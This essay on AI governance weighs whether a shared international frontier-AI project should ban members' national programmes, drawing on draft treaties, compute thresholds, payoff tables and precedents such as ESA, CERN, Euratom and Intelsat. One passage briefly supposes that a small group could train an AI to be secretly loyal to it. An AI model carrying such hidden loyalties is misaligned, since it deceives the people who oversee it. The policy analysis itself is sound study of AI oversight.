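These changes are small. Germany pays 21.39% of the science programme, or about €824m over five years. If its share rose by one percentage point, it would pay about €39m more over those five years, or less than €8m a year. Even if all of that came out of the national space programme, the programme would shrink by only about 2%, which would be very hard to detect in a budget that has fallen by 26% since 2022 for other reasons. Data on all the members over several decades might show an average effect, but probably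 not a separate figure for Germany, France or Italy.

Unexpected cost overruns could produce larger changes. States in an optional programme usually have to keep paying when its cost rises moderately, so researchers could compare these states' national budgets in the following years with those of states that stayed out. They would need to count money from outside the space ministry's budget, because France used its recovery plan to fund Ariane 6, which would otherwise look like a cut in its ordinary ESA payment.

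Comparing fields within one country would help with the problem of a common threat. If Germany's higher pledge for Earth observation crowded out national work, its national spending on Earth observation should have fallen relative to its national spending on another field, such as communications. Both fields depend on the same finance ministry and face many of the same political pressures. ESA already publishes pledges by state and programme, but researchers would also need national spending by field and actual yearly payments to ESA, both in constant prices. They would have to separate out military spending and count projects such as Iride and ESCA+ as national.

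## The case for banning national frontier AI under a shared project

National space programmes may take money and suppliers away from ESA, but they rarely defeat its purpose, which is to give Europe more capacity in space. A French or Italian satellite adds capacity even if it duplicates a shared one. A shared AI project, in which several states would jointly develop advanced AI, could have a similar aim. If governments pooled their money to build models that none could afford alone, a member's own model would at worst waste money.

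Other proposals for a shared project aim to slow or limit the development of dangerous AI capabilities. A member that raced ahead at home would defeat that aim, however carefully the shared laboratory worked. People who take this view want the treaty to include an exclusivity clause, which would forbid or restrict members' own work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

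### Why each state might race

A state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification, so that each state can be confident the others are holding back too. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty against building superintelligence.

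A hypothetical example shows how the fear of falling behind could wreck a shared project. States A and B both belong to the project and have agreed to develop AI slowly, but each is allowed to keep a fast national programme as well. Let *D* be the expected damage to each state from one fast programme, for example through loss of control over a system. A state gains *G* if it alone is ahead and loses *L* if it alone is behind. If both keep programmes, neither is ahead and each suffers the damage from both programmes.

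Neither keeps a programme: 0 for each

Only one keeps a programme: *G* − *D* for that state, −*L* − *D* for the other

Both keep programmes: −2*D* for each

With *D* = 2, *G* = 3 and *L* = 3, the payoffs are:

| | B keeps no programme | B keeps a programme |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps no programme** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A keeps a programme** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A is better off with a programme whatever B does. A gets +1 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −4 instead of −5 if B races. B faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and end up at −4, although both would prefer 0.

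The result holds only if *G* and *L* are both larger than *D*. Suppose the danger is greater, with *D* = 4 and *L* = 5. Racing alone now yields −1, worse than the 0 from joint restraint, but a state that expects its partner to race will also race, because −8 is better than −9. The members then mainly need proof that nobody is racing. If *D* is larger than both *G* and *L*, no well-informed government wants a fast programme. A ban could still be useful, because governments disagree about the danger and one that underestimates it may race anyway.

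Satellites do not fit the table, because an Italian radar satellite does Germany no harm and is useful to Italy whether or not Germany has one. Germany may even benefit, as the exchanges of military images show. Both states can therefore be better off if each builds its own.

An exclusivity clause changes the outcome only if members expect a large enough penalty for breaking it. In the table, racing is always worth 1 more than holding back, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. If members have an even chance of discovering a secret programme, the actual penalty has to be more than 2.

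The example also leaves out countries that never join. If one of them races, the members could suffer the loss *L* even if they all keep their promises to each other. Proposals for a ban therefore need some way to influence non-members.

### MAGIC, a single permitted developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early and very strict proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the valuable work people do. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power, and its members would ban all other training on that scale. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue.

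The project would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and try to redesign them so that people could understand and limit what they do. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the redesigned ones safe. If it could not, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues call the disadvantage of this caution a "safety tax", and expect unsafe systems to win wherever developers compete. A laboratory prepared to stop for years needs a ban on its competitors much more than one that intends to stay ahead.

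To enforce the ban, members would order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That is less convincing now that some developers own very large data centres. The largest known one, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. A rule for cloud companies would have to cover SpaceX's use of its own machines. The proposal would also tighten control of AI chips by registering who holds them and banning exports to countries that refuse to take part.

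Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home and then turning those bans into a treaty, so the ban would come before the shared project. They concede that a single laboratory might slow safety research, and would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Members could perhaps host some of these and keep their researchers at home, although the work would belong to MAGIC.

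### MacAskill's draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed plan in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He modelled it on the satellite operator Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. France and Italy could join later by buying a share.

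MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it has "breathing space" when AI begins to speed up AI research. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But the project would first try to get well ahead of everyone else, by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise run. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for more control over its development. His plan therefore restrains development less directly than MAGIC. Members would give up their own programmes at the start, but the project would slow down only later, and only if it chose to use its lead that way.

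The plan describes the ban in several ways. In the summary, members "agree to ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". A later passage limits this to frontier models trained for AI research and development. The draft treaty is looser still. It lets members train models below 10^27 FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training) without approval. They may train larger models if the project approves and they accept oversight to check that the models cannot "meaningfully automate" AI research and development.

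This amounts to a licence, and its strictness depends on what "meaningfully" means. In *My picture of the present in AI* (spring 2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive and sped up overall AI progress by 15 to 20%. If inspectors counted help on that scale, hardly any general-purpose frontier model would pass, and the licence would work almost like a ban. If they counted only systems that can do research with no human help, a member could probably keep a substantial national programme. A large model trained only to predict protein shapes should pass either way.

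### Who could approve an outside run

Members of MacAskill's project would have votes according to their equity, the share of the project each one owns. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founding members would hold 15% between them. The draft reserves 10% for countries in good standing and puts the remaining 23% up for sale to other countries and to companies, which would get no votes.

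Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. The draft requires two thirds for a list of major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which company should build it. The list does not include approving an outside training run or changing the training threshold, which the draft lets the organisation set. The American government could therefore approve a run by an American company, refuse a German one and raise the threshold, even if every other member objected.

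Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, but this threshold protects the United States too. If it trained a model without approval, the other members would have at most 48% of the votes, too few to act against it.

The draft treaty could even give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself, depending on who buys the equity. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would lose that majority if other countries bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. MacAskill probably did not intend to allow such a majority, since he describes the American share as 52% of votes. His summary also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

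Such a treaty could leave Germany or Japan with the −5 in the payoff table, holding back while the United States does not. Their share of the project's profits and technology might offset some of that loss. They would also have some physical means of resisting, since leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres with kill switches, and each would keep part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But these safeguards cover only the project's own data centres and models, so they would not stop a separate American training run.

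The obvious fix is to treat approvals and changes to the threshold as major decisions that need the founding members' consent, and to deny a vote to any member accused of breaking the rules. But the United States might then refuse to join. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a version of the same plan. In a footnote, MacAskill defends the American majority on the assumption that no plan can succeed without the United States and that it would not accept less influence. He also writes there that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

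### Belfield's staged plan

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would let national programmes continue at first. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, built up in five stages:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it.
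3. If the pilot succeeds, they build bigger clusters, with a new decision on each one, roughly every one to two years.
4. The partnership takes in the remaining private and national frontier projects.
5. It makes agreements with adversaries, who could monitor the project but would not be members.

In Belfield's fourth stage, manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else for a fixed period. The partnership would later pass the older chips on to licensed companies and agencies. Belfield writes that this would not mean "banning" private developers. Those outside the partnership could still make smaller models or adapt the shared ones.

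Chip controls would affect a national programme in much the same way as an exclusivity clause, because a government without the newest chips could not stay at the frontier for long. They have some practical advantages over a written ban, since the limit rises with each generation of hardware and the partners do not need to vote on individual training runs. But they depend on the continued cooperation of a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They are also less effective against China, which makes its own AI chips. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

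Smaller members would have even less formal power in Belfield's project than in MacAskill's. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could complain or leave.

A gradual start is politically easier, since no government has to give up its programme before the shared one works. But members could go on racing for years, and the models they build in that time would be hard to get rid of. Barnett points out that a state that has trained a model others know about may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and a frontier model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. If a member trained a dangerous model before the fourth stage, taking its programme into the partnership would not remove the danger.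 This is a good reason to impose a ban early, as MAGIC would, at least for anyone who thinks dangerous models are only a few years away.

### Most frontier developers are companies

ESA's rules on national programmes apply to projects that member states themselves undertake. Similar wording in an agreement on a shared AI project would not cover most frontier AI, because companies build it. OpenAI alone had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, comparable to ESA's entire budget for the year. A government that had promised not to run a frontier programme could buy what it needed from a domestic company.

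MacAskill's draft treaty does not explicitly cover companies. Member countries agree not to train models above the threshold without approval, and a non-member stays in good standing if it has not itself tried to do so. Judging by the plan's summary, he almost certainly wants to cover companies too, so the wording is probably a mistake. But a government with a leading AI company would still have an incentive to read it literally.

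According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I of the MIRI draft forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone else in their jurisdiction work towards it. Each government would then have to stop its own companies through domestic law. A company might move its training to a country that had not signed. Belfield would discourage such "compute havens" by refusing to sell them advanced chips.

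A ban on private training would be expensive, and the companies would fight it. Belfield thinks that nationalising them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, while seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He also notes that technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and that much of their value depends on AI, so no American government would want to destroy that value. He would instead let them profit as partners. MacAskill would hire one or more companies to build the shared models and let others buy equity. That would suit the companies that won the contract, but a company that lost would have to give up its own frontier models for a minority share in a project run by its rivals, and would probably lobby its government for an exemption.

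### A threshold that ages

The amount of computing in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer uses them and for how long:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A commenter on Greenblatt's post considered 200,000 H100s, each able to do about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Running at 40% of capacity for three months, they would do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, slightly above MacAskill's threshold. This roughly agrees with an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 chips. Also at 40% of capacity, all of Colossus 2 could reach 10^27 in less than ten days, and Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia in about four and a half months.

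Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate whether the models of 2026 crossed the draft treaty's threshold. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Greenblatt first guessed about 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then lowered the figure to perhaps half that. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27, rising to 2 × 10^28 in 2028. The threshold is very close to the 2026 frontier, and on the higher estimates companies have already passed it.

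Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a threshold fixed at 10^27 FLOP will soon cover every new frontier model. That would help a shared project control the frontier, but the project would also have to judge many more applications. Epoch AI counted the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

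Better methods are a greater problem, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies three rates in that range to a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the number of H100s that could train it in three months, on the commenter's assumptions.

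| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | about 18,000 |
| 10 times | 10^26 | 10^25 | about 1,600 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | about 45 |

Even at the slowest rate, a member could soon build a model as capable as those the treaty was meant to control while staying well below the threshold. At the fastest rate, it could do so in a small server room. The range is so wide that nobody can be confident a threshold chosen today will still work in two years.

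Training compute is also becoming a less reliable sign of ability. Early rules focused on pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and the compute used to run a model have become more important. MacAskill's draft does not specify whether later rounds of training count towards the 10^27 FLOP threshold. If they do not, a member could train a model to just below the threshold and then keep improving it.

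Supporters of a ban generally reply that the threshold has to change. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, and MacAskill's project could revise it as methods improve. Starting with a lower threshold would also leave more room for better methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so MacAskill's is at the permissive end. But a limit of 10^24 is only a twentieth of the training compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and would affect far more companies and researchers.

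In MacAskill's project, lowering the threshold would need American consent, and the United States has more large developers to restrict than any other country. The treaty could instead make the threshold fall by a set factor each year unless two thirds of the members voted to keep it. A member that wanted to race would then have to win over others to stop the threshold from falling. But each cut would bring smaller clusters under the rules, and these are more numerous and easier to hide.

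Barnett's plan would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or allows training across many small sites. Without such limits, he thinks, a threshold could hold back AI for only a few months. A member would have to control what its scientists study as well as how many chips they use, which goes far beyond anything ESA requires. Inspectors might keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks this could be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, but much less effective once AI systems can do the research.

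## The case for letting members keep national AI programmes

A treaty that controls what scientists study and how many chips a country uses places heavy demands on its members. Governments could refuse to sign it, and an exclusivity clause binds only the states that accept it.

### Whether states would give up their fallback

France, Germany and Italy joined ESA knowing that they could still build satellites if the agency let them down. A member of a shared AI project with an exclusivity clause would have no such fallback. If its partners cut off its access, it would depend on whatever models other countries chose to sell it. As with military satellites, even a small chance of being cut off could justify the cost of a national programme.

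Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to change their views on AI's risks and benefits faster than their views in other fields, so they will probably prefer an agreement they can leave. Members are also more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, especially if they cannot switch off each other's chips and a member that cheats mainly risks its reputation.

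This argument matters most for the United States and China. Most other states have no leading AI company, so they would be giving up national programmes they could hardly afford. But restraint would achieve little without the United States and China, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees little prospect that both would close their domestic efforts in favour of a joint project (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*).

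Supporters of a ban can reply that membership is worth little if every member keeps racing. In the invented payoff table in the previous section, two states that both keep fast programmes get −4 whether or not they have signed a treaty. Finke expects governments to care less about sovereignty the more they fear AI. If so, a government that insists on its own frontier programme is probably not yet worried enough for any treaty of this kind to hold.

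A right to leave would make an exclusivity clause easier to accept. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that members could respond if a non-member began to catch up. But a state that left with 100,000 H100 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty, about four months after leaving, so its former partners would have roughly eight months' warning, including the notice period.

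MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable all but its smallest groups of AI chips, which would leave it without the means to run a large AI programme of its own.

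A time limit might be a better compromise. Finke suggests a fixed period of restrictions, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for relaxing them. A government that would reject a permanent exclusivity clause might accept a five-year one. But Finke notes that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the time preparing to go faster afterwards.

### A check on the sole developer

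Even if every state joined, a single project would hold a great deal of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of moving Western AI development into one project. Fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would probably work more closely with the American government. A small group could also more easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to that group, because fewer independent experts would be able to notice.

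The project could have internal checks, such as limits on its legal powers. Forethought objects that these would be a matter of policy, so a project that had become very powerful could ignore them, whereas a company has to take its competitors into account to survive. It tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is. One project would reduce racing between Western companies and might be harder to steal from, but China might respond by speeding up.

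The research note is mainly about companies, but much of its reasoning also applies to states. If the American government took over a shared project, a German or Japanese programme near the frontier could offer other countries an alternative. The national programme's engineers could also recognise misuse that outsiders would miss.

Shared control is the main alternative to keeping competitors. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider a first AGI project that improves its systems so quickly that it becomes, in effect, a world government. They think it should then belong to several democracies. In their simple model, each country's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If doing so requires four leaders to cooperate, the risk falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

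The model assumes that the four risks are independent and that all four governments share control. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that pushed all four towards authoritarian rule, the risk would be at least 5%. In MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States can take most decisions alone, so for those decisions the risk would still be 20%. Including several governments is a good answer to the concentration argument only if the voting rules give them a share of control.

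National programmes have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Belfield warns that a national frontier project would concentrate power and that a government could misuse it to undermine democracy. Several such projects might limit each other's power internationally, but each could still threaten its own country's citizens.

A national programme also has to be close to the frontier to be much of a check on the shared project. If the shared project were improving its systems very quickly, a rival a year behind might be powerless. But if all members stayed close to the frontier, they would be running the race that the treaty was meant to stop. This is the hardest conflict between checking the shared project and stopping the race, and better drafting of the treaty would not remove it.

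Some checks do not require a second frontier model. Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that a company's data centres run only while enough of those countries send a signal. With nine members and a minimum of seven signals, stopping the data centres would take any three members. The keys would not help if the host government had already copied the model to machines elsewhere. Members would therefore still want their own experts inside the project, with the right to examine its models and report home.

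### Limits that bind every developer

An exclusivity clause lets one developer do what it forbids everyone else to do. A treaty could instead set the same limit for all developers, whether companies, national laboratories or joint projects. The MIRI draft takes this approach. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, without first setting up a shared laboratory.

Its main rule divides training runs by size:

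| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no need to report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |

The upper limit is a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models already trained above the upper limit by mid-2025. Owners could keep using these models but could not give any of them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

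To enforce the limits, governments would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The draft sets the threshold at 16 because that many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24.

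Members would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue, and a technical body could authorise large training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars. Members could not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a state from working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

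Under these rules, a German national programme could still run existing models, build specialised ones and, with permission, train general models of moderate size. Neither Germany nor anyone else would have a frontier laboratory, so Germany would not have to trust a foreign monopoly. The rules therefore address the concentration argument better than shared control does.

This equality is limited, however. Every run between the two thresholds needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be present at the site. The United States and China initially make up the whole Executive Council, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Germany would face the same compute limits as the United States but would have no vote on changing them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as flexible and expect other powerful states to negotiate for a place. They also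 accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Supporters of MAGIC would object that the draft stops careful developers as well as careless ones. Their single laboratory could keep working on safer designs during the ban. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but its uniform limit leaves much less room for such work. However, a monopoly would not reduce monitoring much, because inspectors would still have to check data centres worldwide for forbidden runs.

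The draft may only postpone the question of exclusivity, because a uniform limit makes an exclusivity clause unnecessary only while it also applies to the shared project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. If members then raised the limit for that project alone, national programmes would be held to a lower limit than the shared one, and the treaty would in effect contain an exclusivity clause.

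### A project meant to catch up

States without leading AI companies might instead set up a shared project to build frontier models so that they do not have to depend on American or Chinese ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the University of Oxford, proposes such a partnership among "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and substantial computing resources that could not stay at the frontier alone.

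The Blueprint contains no rule against members' own programmes, but treats them mainly as a poor investment. In comparing the options, it describes "national champions", domestic companies backed by their governments, as behind the frontier, expensive and likely to duplicate infrastructure. Members' companies would build products on the shared models, much as private firms use public roads. Members could take part to different degrees, and core members would keep their "strategic autonomy".

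Abecassis and colleagues do not discuss whether a member could train a competing frontier model, or use the partnership's methods to do so. They seem to expect the cost to prevent it. They project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6bn in 2028, up from $0.5bn in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost more than $20bn. These costs would deter most governments, though perhaps not one that already had a promising company.

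For a project with this aim, an exclusivity clause would do little to slow AI. The memo gives the following computing capacity for October 2025, in H100 equivalents:

- United States: 1,079,000
- China: 231,000
- the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies: 79,000

The six states had less than 6% of the total. The counts come from a public dataset that misses many chips, but they are good enough to show that a ban on national programmes in these states would have little effect on frontier AI development. If the partnership succeeded, it would add another frontier developer.

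There is still an efficiency case for some exclusivity. The Blueprint argues that a frontier project needs a critical mass of top researchers in a few places, and national laboratories would compete for the same people. They would also compete for chips. The memo values the European Union's planned AI infrastructure at more than €20bn, roughly what Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure in six months at its late-2026 rate. States with so little to pool have good reason not to split it. But this is the same argument as the one against a second satellite network, and members could meet it by promising minimum contributions, without a ban on national programmes.

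The strongest reason to restrict members from the start is that the project might succeed, and states could agree on limits more easily before they had national laboratories to protect. In particular, they would need to decide how much further a member could train the shared models at home. The Blueprint encourages members' companies to do this, which is useful for building products but could also become a route to a national frontier programme.

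### Shares instead of a treaty

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model leaves AI development to one or more companies and lets people and governments around the world buy shares in them. A government, most likely the US government, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", since foreigners can already invest in several AI developers and their suppliers.

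Bostrom's basic model does not require states to give up national AI programmes. He expects countries such as China to continue theirs even if they own shares, because the host government might one day restrict what the company sells abroad. He thinks owning shares could make rival programmes somewhat smaller or less urgent. In an optional version with only one company, the host government could hinder its competitors, refuse them licences and press other countries to ban theirs. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

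The payoff table from the previous section shows how owning shares in each other's companies could help. A state gained 3 if it alone raced and lost 3 if only its rival did, while each fast programme did 2 units of damage to everyone. Suppose the shares transfer 1.5 from the winner to the loser. Racing alone is then worth 3 − 1.5 − 2, or −0.5, which is less than the 0 from joint restraint. If its rival races, a state gets −3.5 by holding back and −4 by racing too. Holding back is therefore the better choice whether or not the rival races.

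Real shares would probably do less. Dividends cannot compensate a government for military inferiority, and the host state might break its promise not to seize the company. Shareholders may also want the company to move faster. If several companies compete, one that holds back for safety could lose business to the others, so any real restraint would have to come from regulation or a separate treaty. Still, the proposal would be quick to start, and states would give up less under it than under any of the other proposals.

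### Terms between a ban and a free hand

A treaty for a shared project could allow national programmes under conditions. The main options differ in how much they restrain members and how much disclosure they require.

| Term | Effect on restraint | What a state must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Weak, because the run can go ahead | Timing, size and purpose of the run |
| Inspection | Strong only with a limit to enforce | Data centres, chips, training code and data |
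| Capability ceiling | Strong if it applies before training | Compute used, and models for testing |
| Narrow or older systems only | Strong if members also limit further training | What the chips are doing, and why |

*Notice* could follow Annex IV of the ESA Convention, with a deadline before each large run. Early in MIRI's proposed path to a full treaty, the United States and China would tell each other about major runs in advance and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, the hardware that runs them and the location of their data centres. The reports would not cover algorithms or model weights. Governments could accept notice fairly easily. It might calm false fears about secret projects, but a state that learned of a partner's large run might start a larger one.

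Inspection would be a greater burden on members. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft requires access to all the training code and data. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their work mainly through trade secrets, so a company could lose its advantage if an inspector passed on what they saw. The draft tries to limit this risk by supervising access and banning the removal of data from the site. Sensitive facilities, such as military ones, could use more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. Members could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

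Scher and colleagues would prefer a *capability ceiling* based on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. They use compute as a substitute, and they let inspectors test saved copies of a model during training and pause the run if the results are worrying.

In a shared project, members could set the ceiling on national models some way below the project's own best model, which would still leave each member a useful fallback. If the project paused for safety reasons, the ceiling would stay where it was, so no member could lawfully overtake the project. This seems the most promising compromise for a project that aims at restraint, provided that inspectors can enforce the ceiling and members adjust it as training methods improve. The compromise would do less to check abuse of power by the project,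 because national models would always be weaker.

Permitting narrow or older systems would preserve most of the everyday benefits of AI. States would have to reveal the training data of a large medical model, for example, to show that it was not a general-purpose model. For older models, inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training it. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a model did, so limiting those connections could help.

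But a member could also use an older model to do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for this to matter much. Greenblatt estimated that AI tools were already speeding up progress by spring 2026. If that effect grows, inspectors will have to monitor what people ask the models to do as well as how developers train them. Governments would then have to let foreign inspectors see how their own officials and companies use AI, which many would resist more strongly than a visit to a data centre.

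## What earlier treaties did about members' parallel work

Letting foreign inspectors watch a national AI programme would be new, but since 1945 governments have several times created, or tried to create, a joint body in a field where they also wanted their own programmes. Each time, they had to decide how far to restrict those programmes. Four examples, in roughly increasing order of strictness, are the physics laboratory CERN, the nuclear energy community Euratom, the satellite operator Intelsat and the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

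### CERN

CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva for its member states. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts no limit on what members build at home. Under Article II, the shared laboratory must "seek to avoid duplicating research work" that national laboratories are already doing, so far as its own aims allow. The ESA Convention instead places a duty on members, who are to examine existing facilities before they build new ones.

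Members can take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice, and two thirds of them can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations, but having a national accelerator is not grounds for either.

National laboratories flourished at first. France started up its Saturne accelerator in 1958, West Germany founded the DESY laboratory in Hamburg in 1959, and Italy and Britain built machines too. Rising costs later reduced their number. Britain closed its two national accelerators for particle physics in 1977 and 1978 and concentrated on CERN, while DESY ran a large collider until 2007. States came to build the biggest machines at CERN because they did not want to pay for them alone, much as Lefèvre had described for space in 1968.

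CERN had little need for an exclusivity clause because its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results, and because a discovery in Hamburg was as useful to physicists in Geneva as one of their own.

### Euratom

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957 to develop civil nuclear energy together. The treaty restricts national research only lightly. Under Article 5, the Euratom Commission can ask members for their programmes and give opinions that discourage "unnecessary duplication". Companies planning a large nuclear installation must tell the Commission at least three months before they sign the first contracts. The Commission then gives its views but cannot stop the project. ESA's Annex IV requires similar notice.

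Euratom's rules on nuclear fuel are much stricter. Article 52 gives a common supply agency the "exclusive right" to conclude contracts for ores and nuclear fuels, and Article 86 makes the enriched uranium and plutonium under Euratom's safeguards the property of the Community. On paper, a member could hardly run a reactor without involving Euratom.

The treaty's safeguards have a large gap, however, because Article 84 exempts materials that a state is processing for "defence requirements". In January 1956, a committee led by Jean Monnet, one of the architects of European integration, had proposed that the new community should be purely peaceful. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, at first leaned the same way. But many French deputies would not give up the option of a bomb, and in July Mollet assured the National Assembly that Euratom would leave it open. France broke no Euratom rule when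 it tested its first bomb on 13 February 1960, about two years after the treaty took effect, using plutonium from its own reactors at Marcoule. West Germany could not use the exemption this way, because it had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

In the civil field, the Commission's inspectors check that users do not divert nuclear materials from their declared purpose. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can warn it, put it under outside administration for up to four months or take its nuclear material away. The Commission can also take a state to the Court of Justice, as it did after France stopped using the supply agency on the ground that the supply rules had lapsed. The Court ruled against France in December 1971, but could not fine states at that time.

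National civil programmes grew as well. France, Germany and Italy each backed their own reactor designs and companies. After Euratom's second five-year research programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on another. France had also wanted a joint plant to enrich uranium. Its partners preferred cheap American fuel, so France built one alone at Pierrelatte, mainly for its weapons.

A shared AI project could leave a similar gap. If it controlled the supply of AI chips but exempted the armed forces, a member could move its frontier programme to its defence ministry.

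### Intelsat's single system

Intelsat, the body that William MacAskill took as the model for his AI project, was set up in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its interim agreements of that year did not allow regional systems, which was close to an exclusivity clause. The United States had the technology and wanted a single system, which it regarded as a natural monopoly. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they could not.

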